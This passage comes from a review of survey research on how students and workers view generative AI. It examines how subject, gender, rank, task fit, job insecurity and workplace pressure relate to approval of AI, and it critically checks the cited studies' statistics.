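Growing confidence in a tool doesn't necessarily make people more permissive about using it, either. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three rounds of a survey in which participants came to see AI as more reliable. The share who classed academic use of AI as cheating fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. These percentages would fit groups of only about 20 people, in which five changed answers could produce the whole dip, but participants were still at least as strict at the end as at the start.

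Larger studies that follow the same people over time are rare. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, describe one that surveyed an American sample six times between September 2024 and July 2025. The study could show whether people's attitudes improve before or after they start using AI. The researchers were still analysing the data in January 2026.

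### Learning about AI without using it

People also form opinions from what they read and hear. Duan, Ma’rof and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*, randomly assigned 132 undergraduates at a Chinese university to spend six weeks learning about AI in one of three ways. Some took an online course with expert lectures, some joined discussions led by a trained moderator, and some did their own research from a list of articles, videos and case studies. The experiment tested the effects of learning about AI, so it can't show how using a chatbot changes attitudes.

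The researchers measured how far each student's attitude was from 3, the neutral point on a five-point scale. The table shows the average change in that distance, so a positive number means views became more extreme.

| How students learned about AI | After six weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Online course | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Moderated discussion | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Own research | +0.22 | +0.19 |

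This distance measures how extreme each person's view is, although Duan and colleagues call it polarisation. The score would rise if every student moved from 3 to 4, even though they all agreed. It would not change for a student who switched sides by moving from 2 to 4.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers give two figures for how widely attitudes varied before the course, standard deviations of 0.86 and 0.20. If 0.86 is right, a typical student started about 0.7 points from neutral, and the course reduced that distance by about a fifth. If 0.20 is right, the typical distance was about 0.16 points, and the course left almost everybody exactly neutral, which is hard to believe.

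The researchers suggest that students who did their own research favoured material that confirmed their existing views. This is plausible, and it would apply to both critics and enthusiasts. But every group received some information, so the experiment can't show how much attitudes would have changed over six weeks without any.

### How many people quit

Good figures on how many people stop using generative AI are scarce, partly because researchers more often ask people whether they want to stop than check whether they have. *Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers*, for example, covers teachers' wish to stop but not how many of them did.

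In the HEPI survey, 95% of British undergraduates had used AI that academic year, so at most about 5% could have tried it earlier and given it up completely. Even if all of them disliked AI, losing them would have raised approval among the remaining users by only two or three points.

The limit is much higher for American adults. Quinnipiac's figures imply that 73% have used AI, while 49% told Pew they use chatbots. If both polls had asked about the same tools, 24% of adults, or a third of those who have tried AI, would have stopped. The true share is probably lower, because Quinnipiac also asked about uses such as generating images, which don't require a chatbot. But selection could still explain a good deal of the gap between American users and non-users.

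A steady rate of use can also hide turnover among users. About 22% of young Americans used AI daily in both of Gallup's surveys, but they were not necessarily the same people. Many people may cut down without quitting. The 20% who use AI once every few months could include new users, occasional users and people who have nearly stopped. Marta still asks for summaries but no longer relies on them for anything she will cite. She has quit for that purpose, but a survey would count her as a user.

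The students interviewed for *Generative AI Usage of University Students* (2026) used AI more after good experiences, such as being able to ask "dumb" questions without embarrassment. A poor experience with one tool made them less willing to use it again or to try others.

Errors don't always drive people away. One student whose logs Ammari and colleagues examined kept going through 141 turns of ChatGPT errors, testing one variation of the code after another. The student had a definite problem to solve and could see whether each attempt worked.

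People who keep using AI find out when it improves, while those who quit may not. Someone who stopped in 2023 because a chatbot invented a reference may still be judging AI by a model that few people now use. The gap in attitudes between users and former users could therefore widen even if former users' views stayed the same.

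## Which students take which stance

A student's background only weakly predicts their stance. Most surveys report only simple percentages for each group, so a gap between history and chemistry students could come from the subjects or from the kind of people who choose them. Some of the clearest differences are also in students' use of AI rather than their stance on it.

### Subject

Arts and humanities students stood out on all four questions that Stephenson and Armstrong broke down by subject in the HEPI survey of British undergraduates.

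| | Arts and humanities | Social sciences | Health | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI content would get a good grade in my subject (agree) | 25% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| Using AI effectively is essential to thrive today (disagree) | 21% | 11% | 8% | 16% |
| I had used generative AI at school (agree) | 41% | 49% | 48% | 59% |
| My lecturers help me develop AI skills for my career (agree) | 26% | 50% | 44% | 53% |

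The chart shows that 21% of arts and humanities students disagree that AI skills are essential, although the accompanying text gives this as the share who agree. About 59% agree, so even in the most sceptical subjects, most students think they will need AI.

Students can doubt that AI would get a good grade without rejecting it. A philosophy student may think a chatbot argues badly and still ask it to explain Kant. Arts and humanities students also get the least help from their lecturers, so some of their scepticism may come from having had less chance to learn what AI can do. Opinion in a subject can also change quickly, as it did in the social sciences, where the share of students who thought AI would get a good grade rose from 33% to 41% in a year.

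Use differs more widely by subject. In a YouGov survey of over 2,200 UK students, 46% of those in humanities and social sciences had never used AI tools for study tasks, compared with 17% in business (Bristow, *How can evolving student attitudes inform institutional Gen-AI initiatives?*). Bristow works for Studiosity, which commissioned the survey and sells AI study support to universities.

Most engineering students use AI heavily, but they also worry about it. Li, Koloutsou-Vakakis and colleagues (2026), in *University Students' Engagement with Generative AI*, collected 842 responses from students on engineering courses at the University of Illinois in 2025. Generative AI was used several times a day by 56% and never by fewer than 1%, yet 71% were at least moderately concerned about its possible negative effects.

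The students' major, year of study and programming experience made no clear difference to how accurate or easy to use they found AI. Students with more programming experience were generally more optimistic that AI could improve their learning, but thought less of its creativity.

Li and colleagues tested each background factor separately and reported which differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were. The few percentages they give are doubtful. They report that the share of students who agreed they would later manage on their own the tasks AI now helps them with rose with programming experience, from 78.6% to 89.6%. But only 75% of the whole sample agreed, which is lower than the share in any of the groups. The percentages may belong to the statement that AI can enhance learning, with which 89% agreed.

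### Gender

In most surveys, men use generative AI more than women do. *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (Jackson, 2025) reports on an analysis of 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people, not only students. At Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes found that 89.0% of men and 78.6% of women used AI. In the YouGov survey, 42% of women had never used it for study, twice the share of men. In the HEPI survey, men were about 12 percentage points more likely than women to have used AI at school, a slightly narrower gap than the year before.

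Savoldi and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.40 for women in their Italian survey, which sounds like a much bigger gap. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. Among men, 810 had used a chatbot in the past year and 126 had not, so their odds were about 6.4. Among women, 700 had and 237 had not, so their odds were about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 6.4 gives an odds ratio of 0.46, and adjusting for age, region, income and education lowers it to 0.40.

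Women's odds of having used a chatbot were 60% lower than men's, but the difference in percentages was only 12 points, with 75% of the women and 87% of the men having used one. When most people do something, an odds ratio makes the gap look much larger than the percentages do.

The Italian model also predicts whether adults of any age had used a chatbot, not whether students approve of one. After adjustment for experience with related tools such as machine translation, the gender gap was only five points among people aged 18 to 34, compared with 17 among those aged 65 and over.

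Studies of students' attitudes don't agree on the direction of the gap:

- In *Medical students’ knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding artificial intelligence*, a survey of 575 students in Duhok and Zakho in Iraq, 18% of men and 9% of women had a positive attitude to AI. The odds ratio was 0.46 after adjustment.
- In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a study of 109 pupils, girls had more favourable beliefs about AI than boys (3.68 against 3.09), a large difference.
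- Liang, Mao and Reiss (2025), in *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, found no gender difference among 864 Chinese students, although men were slightly more positive in their earlier sample of 547.
- *The Role of Personality Traits in Nursing Students’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* found no clear difference either.

Different benefits may matter to men and women. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), men in the humanities and social sciences reported larger gains than women in independent thinking, creativity and motivation, but the two groups reported almost equal gains in academic performance.

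The most detailed explanation of the gender gap in use comes from Norway, where Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at a leading business school between November 2023 and April 2024 for *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* About 76% of men and 61% of women used AI at least occasionally, and men were more than twice as likely to pay for it (23% against 11%). Almost all the students took the same courses, so choice of subject can't explain the gap.

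Men and women trusted ChatGPT's information equally, and equal shares said it saved time. But women enjoyed it less, were less likely to think it improved grades or learning, and were less likely to try again after a poor answer. They were also more inclined to see using it to help solve assignments as cheating; half of the women disagreed that it was, compared with 64% of the men.

When Carvajal and colleagues adjusted for all these attitudes, along with background and experience, the gap in regular use shrank from 15 points to less than one. That doesn't make gender irrelevant, because enjoying ChatGPT and thinking it useful are a large part of endorsing it. The adjustment mostly shows that women used it less because they had a lower opinion of it, but doesn't explain why their opinion was lower.

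The gap came mainly from first-year students. Only 34% of first-year women used AI regularly, compared with at least 85% of women in later years. Women with high admission grades also used it much less than women with low ones, while men's use hardly varied with their grades. But only 145 women gave a valid grade, about 30 in each fifth of the grade range. The survey is also nearly three years old, and many women who avoided AI in their first year may use it now.

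### Age

Older adults are much less likely to use chatbots, but age matters less among students because most are close in age. Compared with people under 35, Savoldi and colleagues report odds ratios for chatbot use of 0.39 at ages 35 to 54, 0.26 at 55 to 64 and 0.11 at 65 and over. Adjusting for experience with related tools raises the last figure only to 0.15. Among the students Liang and colleagues studied, whose average age was 23, age had no clear link with attitudes.

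Stage of education may matter more than age. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues found that 12% of Dutch high-school pupils taking computing felt frightened of generative AI, compared with about 20% of college and university students. But similar shares of all three groups were optimistic (57% to 62%). Older students are closer to looking for a job, which might explain why they are more afraid without being less hopeful.

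### Social class and paid work

British students from better-off homes use some AI tools more. In the HEPI survey, 59% of students whose household's main earner was in the higher occupational grades had generated text with tools such as ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those whose main earner had a manual job or was unemployed. The gaps were similar for writing code (20% against 13%) and analysing data (19% against 13%). Stephenson and Armstrong point out that ChatGPT has a free version, so cost can't be the only reason. Students from better-off homes may also be more likely to take subjects that involve coding. In Italy, adults who placed themselves in a higher income bracket had 1.7 times the odds of using a chatbot, even after adjustment for education.

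Students with jobs are less likely to dismiss AI. Among British students without paid work, 12% said they had no interest in using AI tools for their studies, compared with between 1% and 9% in the groups who worked. But interest didn't rise steadily with hours. The share with none was 7% among those working under five hours a week, 1% at 10 to 15 hours and 9% at 20 to 25. With seven working groups in a sample of 1,054, chance could easily produce the differences between them.

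Students with jobs may see AI used at work and decide they need to learn it, or they may have less time to study and want to save some. They may also differ from other students in age or subject, which HEPI did not adjust for. The nursing study found no clear difference in attitudes by paid work or income. Lack of interest is uncommon even among students without jobs, 12% of whom reported it.

### Personality and values

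Some studies suggest that personality matters far more than background in determining which stance students take. Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). In *An Analysis of Students’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Glaveanu and Maier (2025) surveyed 508 students in Bucharest with an average age of 34. They sorted those who had used ChatGPT into open (28%), cautious (42%) and distrustful (30%) groups.

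Students with a more open attitude tended to be extraverted (a correlation of 0.56), value autonomy (0.67) and plan their way through difficulties (0.61). Distrustful students were more likely to value safety (−0.69), expect the worst (−0.62) and dwell on their problems (−0.56). Students who like a predictable life would presumably dislike a tool that sometimes invents facts.

These correlations are suspiciously strong. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, which limits how strongly two scores can correlate. Given the reliability that Glaveanu and Maier report, scores for valuing safety and attitude to ChatGPT could not correlate much beyond about 0.8 in either direction, even if both measured the same trait. A correlation of −0.69 is close to that limit, so it would mean that they measure nearly the same trait, scored in opposite directions.

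Their scale also counts caution as distrust. Students lose points for knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes and for trying to understand its limitations, and gain points for believing that they needn't check its answers. A student who has carefully reached a balanced stance could therefore score as distrustful. The sizes of the three groups also mean little, because the researchers based the boundaries on the distribution of scores in the same sample.

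Other studies find much weaker links. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study of attitudes to AI, reports a correlation of only 0.09 with extraversion, and 0.30 with both openness and conscientiousness. Among the Chinese students Liang and colleagues studied, the correlations were 0.17 for extraversion and 0.18 for openness.

Studies disagree most clearly about conscientious students. *Personality, culture, and AI writing tool acceptance*, which combines 44 studies of university students, finds that conscientious and open students accept AI writing tools more readily, and neurotic students less readily. But *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* finds that conscientious medical students in China were less positive about AI, and Liang and colleagues found no clear link. A diligent student might welcome a tool that improves her essay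 but refuse one that does the work for her, so the result may depend on which use of AI the researchers ask about. The 44-study review also found that the link was weaker in cultures that are less comfortable with uncertainty.

Personality may be more closely related to misusing AI than to liking it. In the Chinese study, honesty and humility barely correlated with attitudes toward AI (−0.08), but more honest and humble students reported less cheating with it (−0.38).

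### University rules

British students are almost evenly split over whether their universities encourage them to use AI, and their answers depend partly on where they study. At the research-intensive Russell Group universities, 39% of students felt encouraged, compared with 30% at other universities founded before 1992. The Russell Group figure had been 26% a year earlier. Across all universities, 38% of students said theirs provided AI tools, up from 9% two years before.

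The Norwegian researchers tested the effect of rules by asking students to imagine an eight-week course on environmental policy. Some students, chosen at random, read that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT, and the others read that the professor forbade it. The table shows how many in each group said they were likely to use it.

| | ChatGPT allowed | ChatGPT forbidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
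| Men | 87% | 67% | −21 points |
| Women | 83% | 46% | −37 points |

When ChatGPT was allowed, men and women were about equally likely to say they would use it. A ban put off many more women than men, especially women with high admission grades. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so the rules must have caused the change in stated plans. The gender difference in students' responses to the ban remained after adjusting for their attitudes to AI, so Carvajal and colleagues suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules. But the course was hypothetical, and some students may not have wanted to admit that they would break a ban.

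A student who obeys a ban on AI may still approve of it and wait until the next course to use it. Surveys of use in places with strict rules will therefore overestimate how many students reject AI. Conversely, a student who ignores the ban may use AI reluctantly because he is behind with his work.

When rules are unclear, students have to decide for themselves which uses of AI are acceptable. In the interviews for *Wording Matters* (2026), students often decided that copying AI text was wrong but that using AI as a tool was acceptable if the work remained their own. One student thought that instructors might leave the limits vague on purpose because they knew students would use AI anyway.

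Fear of being accused of cheating discourages some students from using AI, but it also troubles some who avoid it. One student told HEPI that "people with good literacy skills often get accused of AI", so good writers may have particular reason to worry.

### Classmates

Students who think their classmates use AI are more likely to use it themselves. In the Norwegian study, beliefs about other students' use and enjoyment of ChatGPT were among the few best predictors, selected statistically from a long list, of both regular use and paying for a subscription. The link with beliefs about classmates could be peer influence, but people also tend to assume that others behave as they do. Bristow reports that 67% of students who felt they belonged at their university had used AI for study, compared with 47% of those who didn't. Students with more friends on their course may hear more about AI.

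Disapproval seems to make students hide their AI use more than it makes them stop. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom concealed it from classmates and instructors. Some dimmed their screens or closed tabs, and one switched tabs out of embarrassment when a professor was near. Eight were comfortable mentioning it to close friends or among people who used AI openly.

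Stigma can also undermine universities' rules on AI. Students interviewed for *Wording Matters* were reluctant to declare their use where they felt that AI was frowned upon, but declaring it became routine where an instructor accepted AI and asked only for acknowledgement. A student who hears only criticism of AI may therefore think she is the only one using it, when classmates are hiding their use too.

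### How much these predictors explain

None of these studies measured all the predictors, but the share of variance each predictor explains gives a rough comparison. In the table, only the 0.1% is a published figure. The rest are calculated from published percentages and correlations, assuming the four British subject groups were equal in size and so were the two groups in the Norwegian experiment.

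| Predictor | Students | What it predicts | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | UK | Whether AI skills are essential | 2% |
| Subject | UK | Whether AI would get a good grade | 4% |
| Gender | Norway | Using AI at least occasionally | 3% |
| Gender | Iraq | Positive attitude to AI | 2% |
| Gender, age, level of study and subject together | China | Attitude to generative AI | 0.1% |
| Extraversion and openness together | China | Attitude to generative AI | 5% |
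| Permission or ban | Norway | Planning to use ChatGPT | 10% |

Liang and colleagues report that personality explains much more, about 36% of the differences in attitude, once they add three darker traits, such as a tendency to manipulate people. This contradicts their own correlations, which are so weak that all the traits together should explain less than a tenth. Manipulativeness had almost no correlation with attitude (−0.06). Extraversion alone would explain 31% of the differences going by the Romanian figures, but 3% going by the Chinese figures and 1% going by the Japanese ones.

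The Italian model does somewhat better than most of the predictors in the table because it covers adults of all ages. Its pseudo R², which measures how much better it fits than a model that gives everyone the same chance of using a chatbot, is 0.128. Adding experience with related tools raises this to 0.175. How often students use AI is also correlated with their attitudes, but how often they use it is partly a result of their stance.

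Most of these predictors wouldn't change a sensible guess about an individual student. Most British students in every subject group think AI skills are essential, and most Norwegian students of either gender used AI at least occasionally. Knowing whether the professor allowed ChatGPT would sometimes change the guess, since most of the Norwegian women planned to use it when it was allowed and most did not when it was banned.

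## How occupation, rank and pressure at work shape the stance

A professor who dislikes AI can forbid it, as in the Norwegian experiment, but many employers tell their staff to use it. An employee who uses a chatbot every day may be following instructions, so use is a less reliable sign of stance at work than at university. Employees also have more at stake, since AI may change their workload, their pay or whether they keep their job.

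### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has surveyed developers about AI every year since 2023. The latest survey (Stack Overflow, 2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Of the 14,428 people who answered a question about their attitude to using AI tools at work, 62% were favourable, 15% neutral and 22% unfavourable. The table adds earlier figures on use from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and on attitudes from Tech Brew (2025).

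| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | Question changed |
| Favourable towards AI tools | – | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Distrust AI's accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | Question changed |

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of developers using AI tools rose by 17 percentage points, while the share with a favourable view of them fell by 10. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of developers in 2025 used AI tools without viewing them favourably. Developers' biggest frustration was output that was "almost right, but not quite", according to CIO Dive, and experienced developers were the most sceptical.

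Approval has stopped falling, but a two-point rise means little in a survey of volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow finds respondents mainly through its website, blog and email list. Many developers now visit the site less often for simple questions, and those who ask a chatbot instead are less likely to see the survey. The survey may therefore miss some of the keenest users of AI.

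Stack Overflow also describes a huge improvement in trust, from 31% of developers in 2025 to 87% in 2026. Most of this probably comes from the new question, which asked people to choose one of these statements:

| Trust in AI's output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
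| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The 87% includes everyone except those who don't trust AI for most tasks and the few who were unsure or didn't use it. A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose the first statement in 2026 without changing her mind. The answers are more useful as evidence of the balanced stance, because 81% of developers chose one of the three statements that set a condition.

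Developers apply similar conditions to their work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% to deploy, run or repair live systems. Stack Overflow (2026) separately surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April and found that 63% rarely or never let AI agents run entirely on their own.

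The answers on attitude are more spread out than those of the British students described earlier. Scored in the same way, from +2 to −2, they have a variance of about 1.6, which is higher than for any of HEPI's four questions but below the 2 that an even spread would give. The shares fall from 32% "very favourable" to 7% "very unfavourable" without a second peak, so the answers don't form two camps.

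Developers who use AI daily like it more than other developers do. Of these daily users, 71% view it favourably, but the other 29% are neutral, unfavourable or unsure.

Few developers who avoid AI seem to do so on principle. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* surveyed 204 practitioners from 38 countries between May and November 2025. The 38 non-users (19%) gave mostly practical reasons, such as a lack of skills or time. Many of the practitioners' employers provided AI tools, but fewer provided training or clear policies. Some of the non-users might therefore start if their employers gave them time to learn.

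### What employees write about AI

The broadest evidence for comparing occupations comes from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously and list "pros" and "cons" separately. In August 2026, its economist Chris Martin published an analysis of reviews that mention AI. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports that 43% of these mentions were positive, 4% mixed and 53% negative in 2026, compared with 81% positive in 2019.

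Company leaders at director level or above were the most positive. Sales managers praised AI about twice as often as they criticised it, and product managers, recruiters and software engineers also leaned towards praise. Teachers were critical, and Guillaud (2026), in *Quels travailleurs détestent le plus l’IA ?*, describes writers, journalists, accountants, customer-service agents, designers and IT staff as mostly hostile too.

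Between June 2025 and May 2026, 98% of comments about AI by claims adjusters, who assess insurance claims, were critical, according to Claims Journal's *Glassdoor* (2026). The article opens with the claim that adjusters "hate AI the most".

However, the 98% figure is a share of adjusters' comments about AI, not of all adjusters. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, analysed 12 million American Glassdoor reviews and found that only 0.91% of those from 2026 mentioned AI. An adjuster who finds AI mildly useful has little reason to mention it when describing her employer. The number of comments could also be small, since about 40 comments, all but one of them negative, would be enough to produce the figure.

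Many of the comments aren't about the reviewer's own use of AI. Among positive comments, 44% were about the company benefiting from the AI boom and 41% were about it using AI well internally. A positive comment from a sales manager whose firm sells AI products may therefore reflect a good year for commissions. The critical comments were more varied.

| Complaint | Share of critical comments |
|---|---|
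| AI is replacing workers | 20% |
| The company forces employees to use AI | 14% |
| The company puts AI before its core business | 13% |
| The company uses AI to communicate with workers or watch them | 10% |
| The company is moving too slowly on AI | 9% |
| The company expects too much from AI | 8% |
| AI is likely to disrupt or replace the company's business | 7% |

People who complain that their company is moving too slowly on AI presumably want more of it, but their comments count as negative. These complaints make up about 5% of all mentions of AI.

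The fall in the positive share since 2019 also doesn't show that individual employees changed their minds. Keum and Wang found that mentions of AI increased about ninefold between 2021 and 2026. If there were 100 mentions in 2021 and 81 were still positive, there would be 900 in 2026, of which 387 (43%) would be positive. Positive mentions would have grown almost fivefold while their share nearly halved, because criticism grew faster.

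It isn't clear that reviews became more negative over the past year. Glassdoor's *Worried about AI and jobs?* (2025) put the negative share at three in five in August 2025, higher than the 53% for 2026. The AIDE Institute, which tracks companies' use of AI, also analyzed Glassdoor reviews and found much lower figures. According to Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), it found the most negativity at companies whose leaders talked about AI more than they put it into practice, but even there only 27.5% of AI-related reviews were negative, about half of Glassdoor's average. The two analyses must classify reviews differently, so the comparisons between groups within each are more reliable than the overall percentages.

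Unhappy employees may also add AI to a longer list of complaints, and some of the anger at AI in their reviews may be aimed at the people who bought it. HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that reviewers who criticized AI mentioned burnout and job insecurity 3.7 times as often as others, and layoffs six times as often. Glassdoor's ratings of senior leaders have fallen sharply in technology, media and consulting, and Glassdoor (2026) links the drop to layoffs and stricter office attendance rules as well as investment in AI.

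### The argument that stance follows power

Merchant concludes from Glassdoor's results that people's feelings about AI at work probably depend on "how much power you have in the workplace". In his view, employees need both the power to decide when to use AI and enough security not to fear that it will replace them, monitor them or make their work worse if they are to feel good about it. He adds that managers seldom answer for AI's mistakes. A director who sends a clumsy AI-written memo is unlikely to lose her job over it, whereas an accountant is responsible for every figure.

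Keum and Wang make a similar argument in more detail, calling AI a "positional technology" because its benefits and risks depend on a person's rank as well as their occupation. Senior employees decide whether and how a company uses AI. They also spend more time on judgement and coordination, which AI is more likely to assist than to replace. They can benefit whether AI makes their staff more productive or lets the company employ fewer staff.

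A partner and a junior associate at a law firm might use the same AI to draft contracts. If drafting takes two hours instead of two days, the partner gains whether the firm takes on more clients or hires fewer associates. The associate gains only if she keeps her job and gets some of the benefit, perhaps as higher pay or shorter hours.

To test the argument, Keum and Wang sorted reviewers into seven levels, from entry-level staff to senior executives. Each step up in level was associated with more mentions of AI, by 45% to 116% of the average depending on how they adjusted for occupation. The link was about half as strong among employees of the same firm, and it remained when they compared people in the same firm, year and occupation. Directors therefore don't seem keener only because more of them work for successful technology companies.

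Higher rank increased mentions of AI under "pros" more than twice as much as mentions under "cons". Senior employees wrote about AI more positively and tended to connect it with strategy and productivity, while junior employees connected it with skills, careers and relationships at work. Keum and Wang compared the sentences about AI with the rest of the same review, so senior employees being more positive in general would not by itself explain this result.

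Keum and Wang's evidence is stronger on who mentions AI than on who likes it. Too few reviews mention AI to compare their tone among people in the same firm, year and occupation, so some of the difference in tone could reflect different jobs. Senior people who like AI may also be more inclined to review their employers. They found no shift in reviewers' seniority between 2020 and 2026, so a sudden influx of executives is unlikely, but the executives who post could still be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

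Keum and Wang also looked at outsourcing. If senior employees favour AI because they control it and profit from it, they should favour outsourcing for the same reasons. Higher rank was linked to more mentions of outsourcing under "pros" (0.257), while the link under "cons" was not statistically significant. Keum and Wang take this as support for their theory. But the estimate for "cons" was slightly larger (0.269), only less certain, so this part of the study gives little reason to think that senior employees see outsourcing more favourably.

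Surveys find that leaders and staff see AI differently. Keum and Wang cite research by Boston Consulting Group in which 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees were. They also cite a Gallup survey in which 21% of senior leaders reported substantial productivity gains from AI, compared with 13% of employees. Executives who overestimate employees' enthusiasm may see no harm in making AI compulsory.

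Rank is an imperfect measure of power, however. People of higher rank have more control over AI, but they also do different tasks, earn more and usually have more job security, any of which could improve their opinion of it. None of the data directly measures whether people chose to use AI or who kept the gains. An employer could run a better test by making AI compulsory in some randomly chosen teams and optional in others doing the same work.

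### Task fit

People may simply like AI where it does their work well. Claims adjusters complained that it didn't, and one wrote that they often needed 15 to 20 minutes to correct its mistakes. Developers can run code to see whether it works, which may help explain why so many of them trust output they can verify. An adjuster may have to reread the whole claim to check whether a summary left something out.

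The best evidence that task fit shapes users' stance is that the same people accept AI for some tasks and not others. A developer might let AI write familiar code but keep it away from live systems. She has the same rank and the same boss in both cases, so her power at work can't explain the difference, but the greater harm a mistake could do in a live system can.

Task fit explains less of the difference between people with similar jobs. Among Generation Z reviewers on Glassdoor, 42% of men's comments about AI were positive, compared with 21% of women's. Guillaud reports that occupation and industry accounted for none of this gap, a quarter of the gap among millennials and all of it in Generation X. Men and women with the same job title may still do different tasks, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap in Generation Z.

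### Fear of replacement

Claims adjusters also have good reason to fear for their jobs. Claims Journal reports that their occupation lost 13,100 jobs in the past year. Job advertisements for adjusters have fallen 55% from their post-pandemic peak, compared with 36% for other jobs, and those for entry-level adjusters have fallen by nearly half since early 2024. Glassdoor suggests that AI may be responsible. Falling employment could make adjusters resent AI even if something else caused most of the losses.

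Job insecurity is common in other occupations too. In a 2025 Glassdoor poll, 56% of professionals said AI at work had made them question their long-term security. But in a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 30% of employed people said AI had made them more confident about their career prospects, while nearly a quarter said it had made them less so. Unemployed people looking for work were almost twice as likely to say it hurt their prospects.

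Fear of replacement does not seem to be enough to turn people against AI. In most rounds of Gallup's workforce surveys between 2023 and 2026, frequent users worried more about losing their jobs than people who rarely used AI, and the gap reached 6.7 percentage points in 2024. Gallup suggests that frequent users see for themselves how much of their work AI can do.

Daily AI users in Stack Overflow's survey were more favourable towards AI than other developers, so heavy use seems to go with both more approval and more worry. The evidence for approval and worry comes from different groups, and it would be better to ask the same employees about both. Still, an employee could be delighted that AI finishes a report in ten minutes and also worry about what that means for her job. She would be ambivalent, but would look like a critic if asked only about job security.

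Glassdoor's list of complaints also suggests that fear is only part of the explanation. Replacement was the most common complaint, and together with disruption to the company's business it made up 27% of critical comments. Complaints about control, which covered forced use and AI in communication or surveillance, made up 24%. People who complain about forced use may also fear losing their jobs, but at least some of them would presumably object even if their jobs were safe.

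### Professional identity

A job can also be part of how people see themselves. The academics and artists who wanted their work to be their own, and the scientists who enjoyed programming, objected to AI for this reason. Writers, journalists and designers might feel the same, which would fit their critical Glassdoor reviews. But AI also threatens their income, so it's unclear from the reviews whether their criticism comes from pride in their work or fear of losing income.

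The scepticism of experienced developers is easier to explain by their professional identity than by a lack of power, since they usually have more influence at work than beginners. Someone who has spent 20 years learning to write good code may dislike reviewing a machine's attempts. Task fit is another possible explanation, because experts gain less from help with things they already do well and notice more of the mistakes.

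In *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate*, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues (2025) tested something close to professional identity, using AGAWA, a four-item questionnaire they developed to measure attitudes to generative AI as a coworker. It covers usefulness, moral concerns and whether people would accept AI as an assistant or even a supervisor.

The researchers compared AGAWA scores with three possible barriers:

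- unease about interacting with AI
- unease about AI with human characteristics, such as emotions
- the belief that humans are unique or superior to AI.

All three barriers were strongly associated with worse attitudes to AI as a coworker, and people who scored high on one tended to score high on the others. This suggests that people may resist an AI colleague partly because it does things they regard as distinctively human, a belief that might persist even if an employer improved the software.

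However, the 296 participants were Polish students with an average age of 21, most of them in the social sciences. They were mostly imagining a future workplace and had no professional identity built up over decades. The questionnaires for the three barriers came from research on robots, with "robot" changed to "artificial intelligence". Students who feel uneasy talking to AI will naturally be less keen to work with it, so part of the correlation comes from asking about similar feelings twice.

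### When using AI is compulsory

People who like AI are normally more likely to use it, so researchers often treat use as a rough sign of approval. A rule requiring everyone to use AI removes most of that connection. If 50 of a company's 100 employees like AI and only a few people ignore the rule, about half of the company's AI users will be people who don't like it.

| | Number who use AI | Users who like AI | Non-users who like AI |
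|---|---|---|---|
| **Use is optional** | 55 | 45 of 55 (82%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| **Use is compulsory** | 95 | 50 of 95 (53%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

When AI use becomes compulsory, approval among users drops by 29 points, although nobody has changed their mind. Whether someone uses AI accounts for about half of the variation in who likes it when use is optional, but only about 5% when it is compulsory. Counting daily users would therefore suggest a great success, while surveying only users' opinions would seem to show a backlash.

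Approval across the whole company stays at 50% in both cases, so an influx of reluctant users can't by itself explain why Stack Overflow found lower approval among all developers in 2025 than in 2024.

Compulsory use may also weaken the effect that self-perception theory predicts, because an employee whose manager insists on AI can explain her use of it without concluding that she likes it.

SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a report by an association of human-resources professionals, finds that 41% of workers use AI in their jobs. Entry-level and early-career workers feel the most pressure to adopt it, with 45% reporting some. This fits the argument from power, because the people with the least say over AI feel the most pressure to use it.

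In research by the testing company ETS (2026), 60% of workers felt pressure to adopt AI tools before they were ready, and 65% said they used AI mainly because they needed to stay competitive. Such pressure can come from competitors as well as managers. A freelance translator has no manager, but may feel she has to use AI if her rivals use it to charge half as much.

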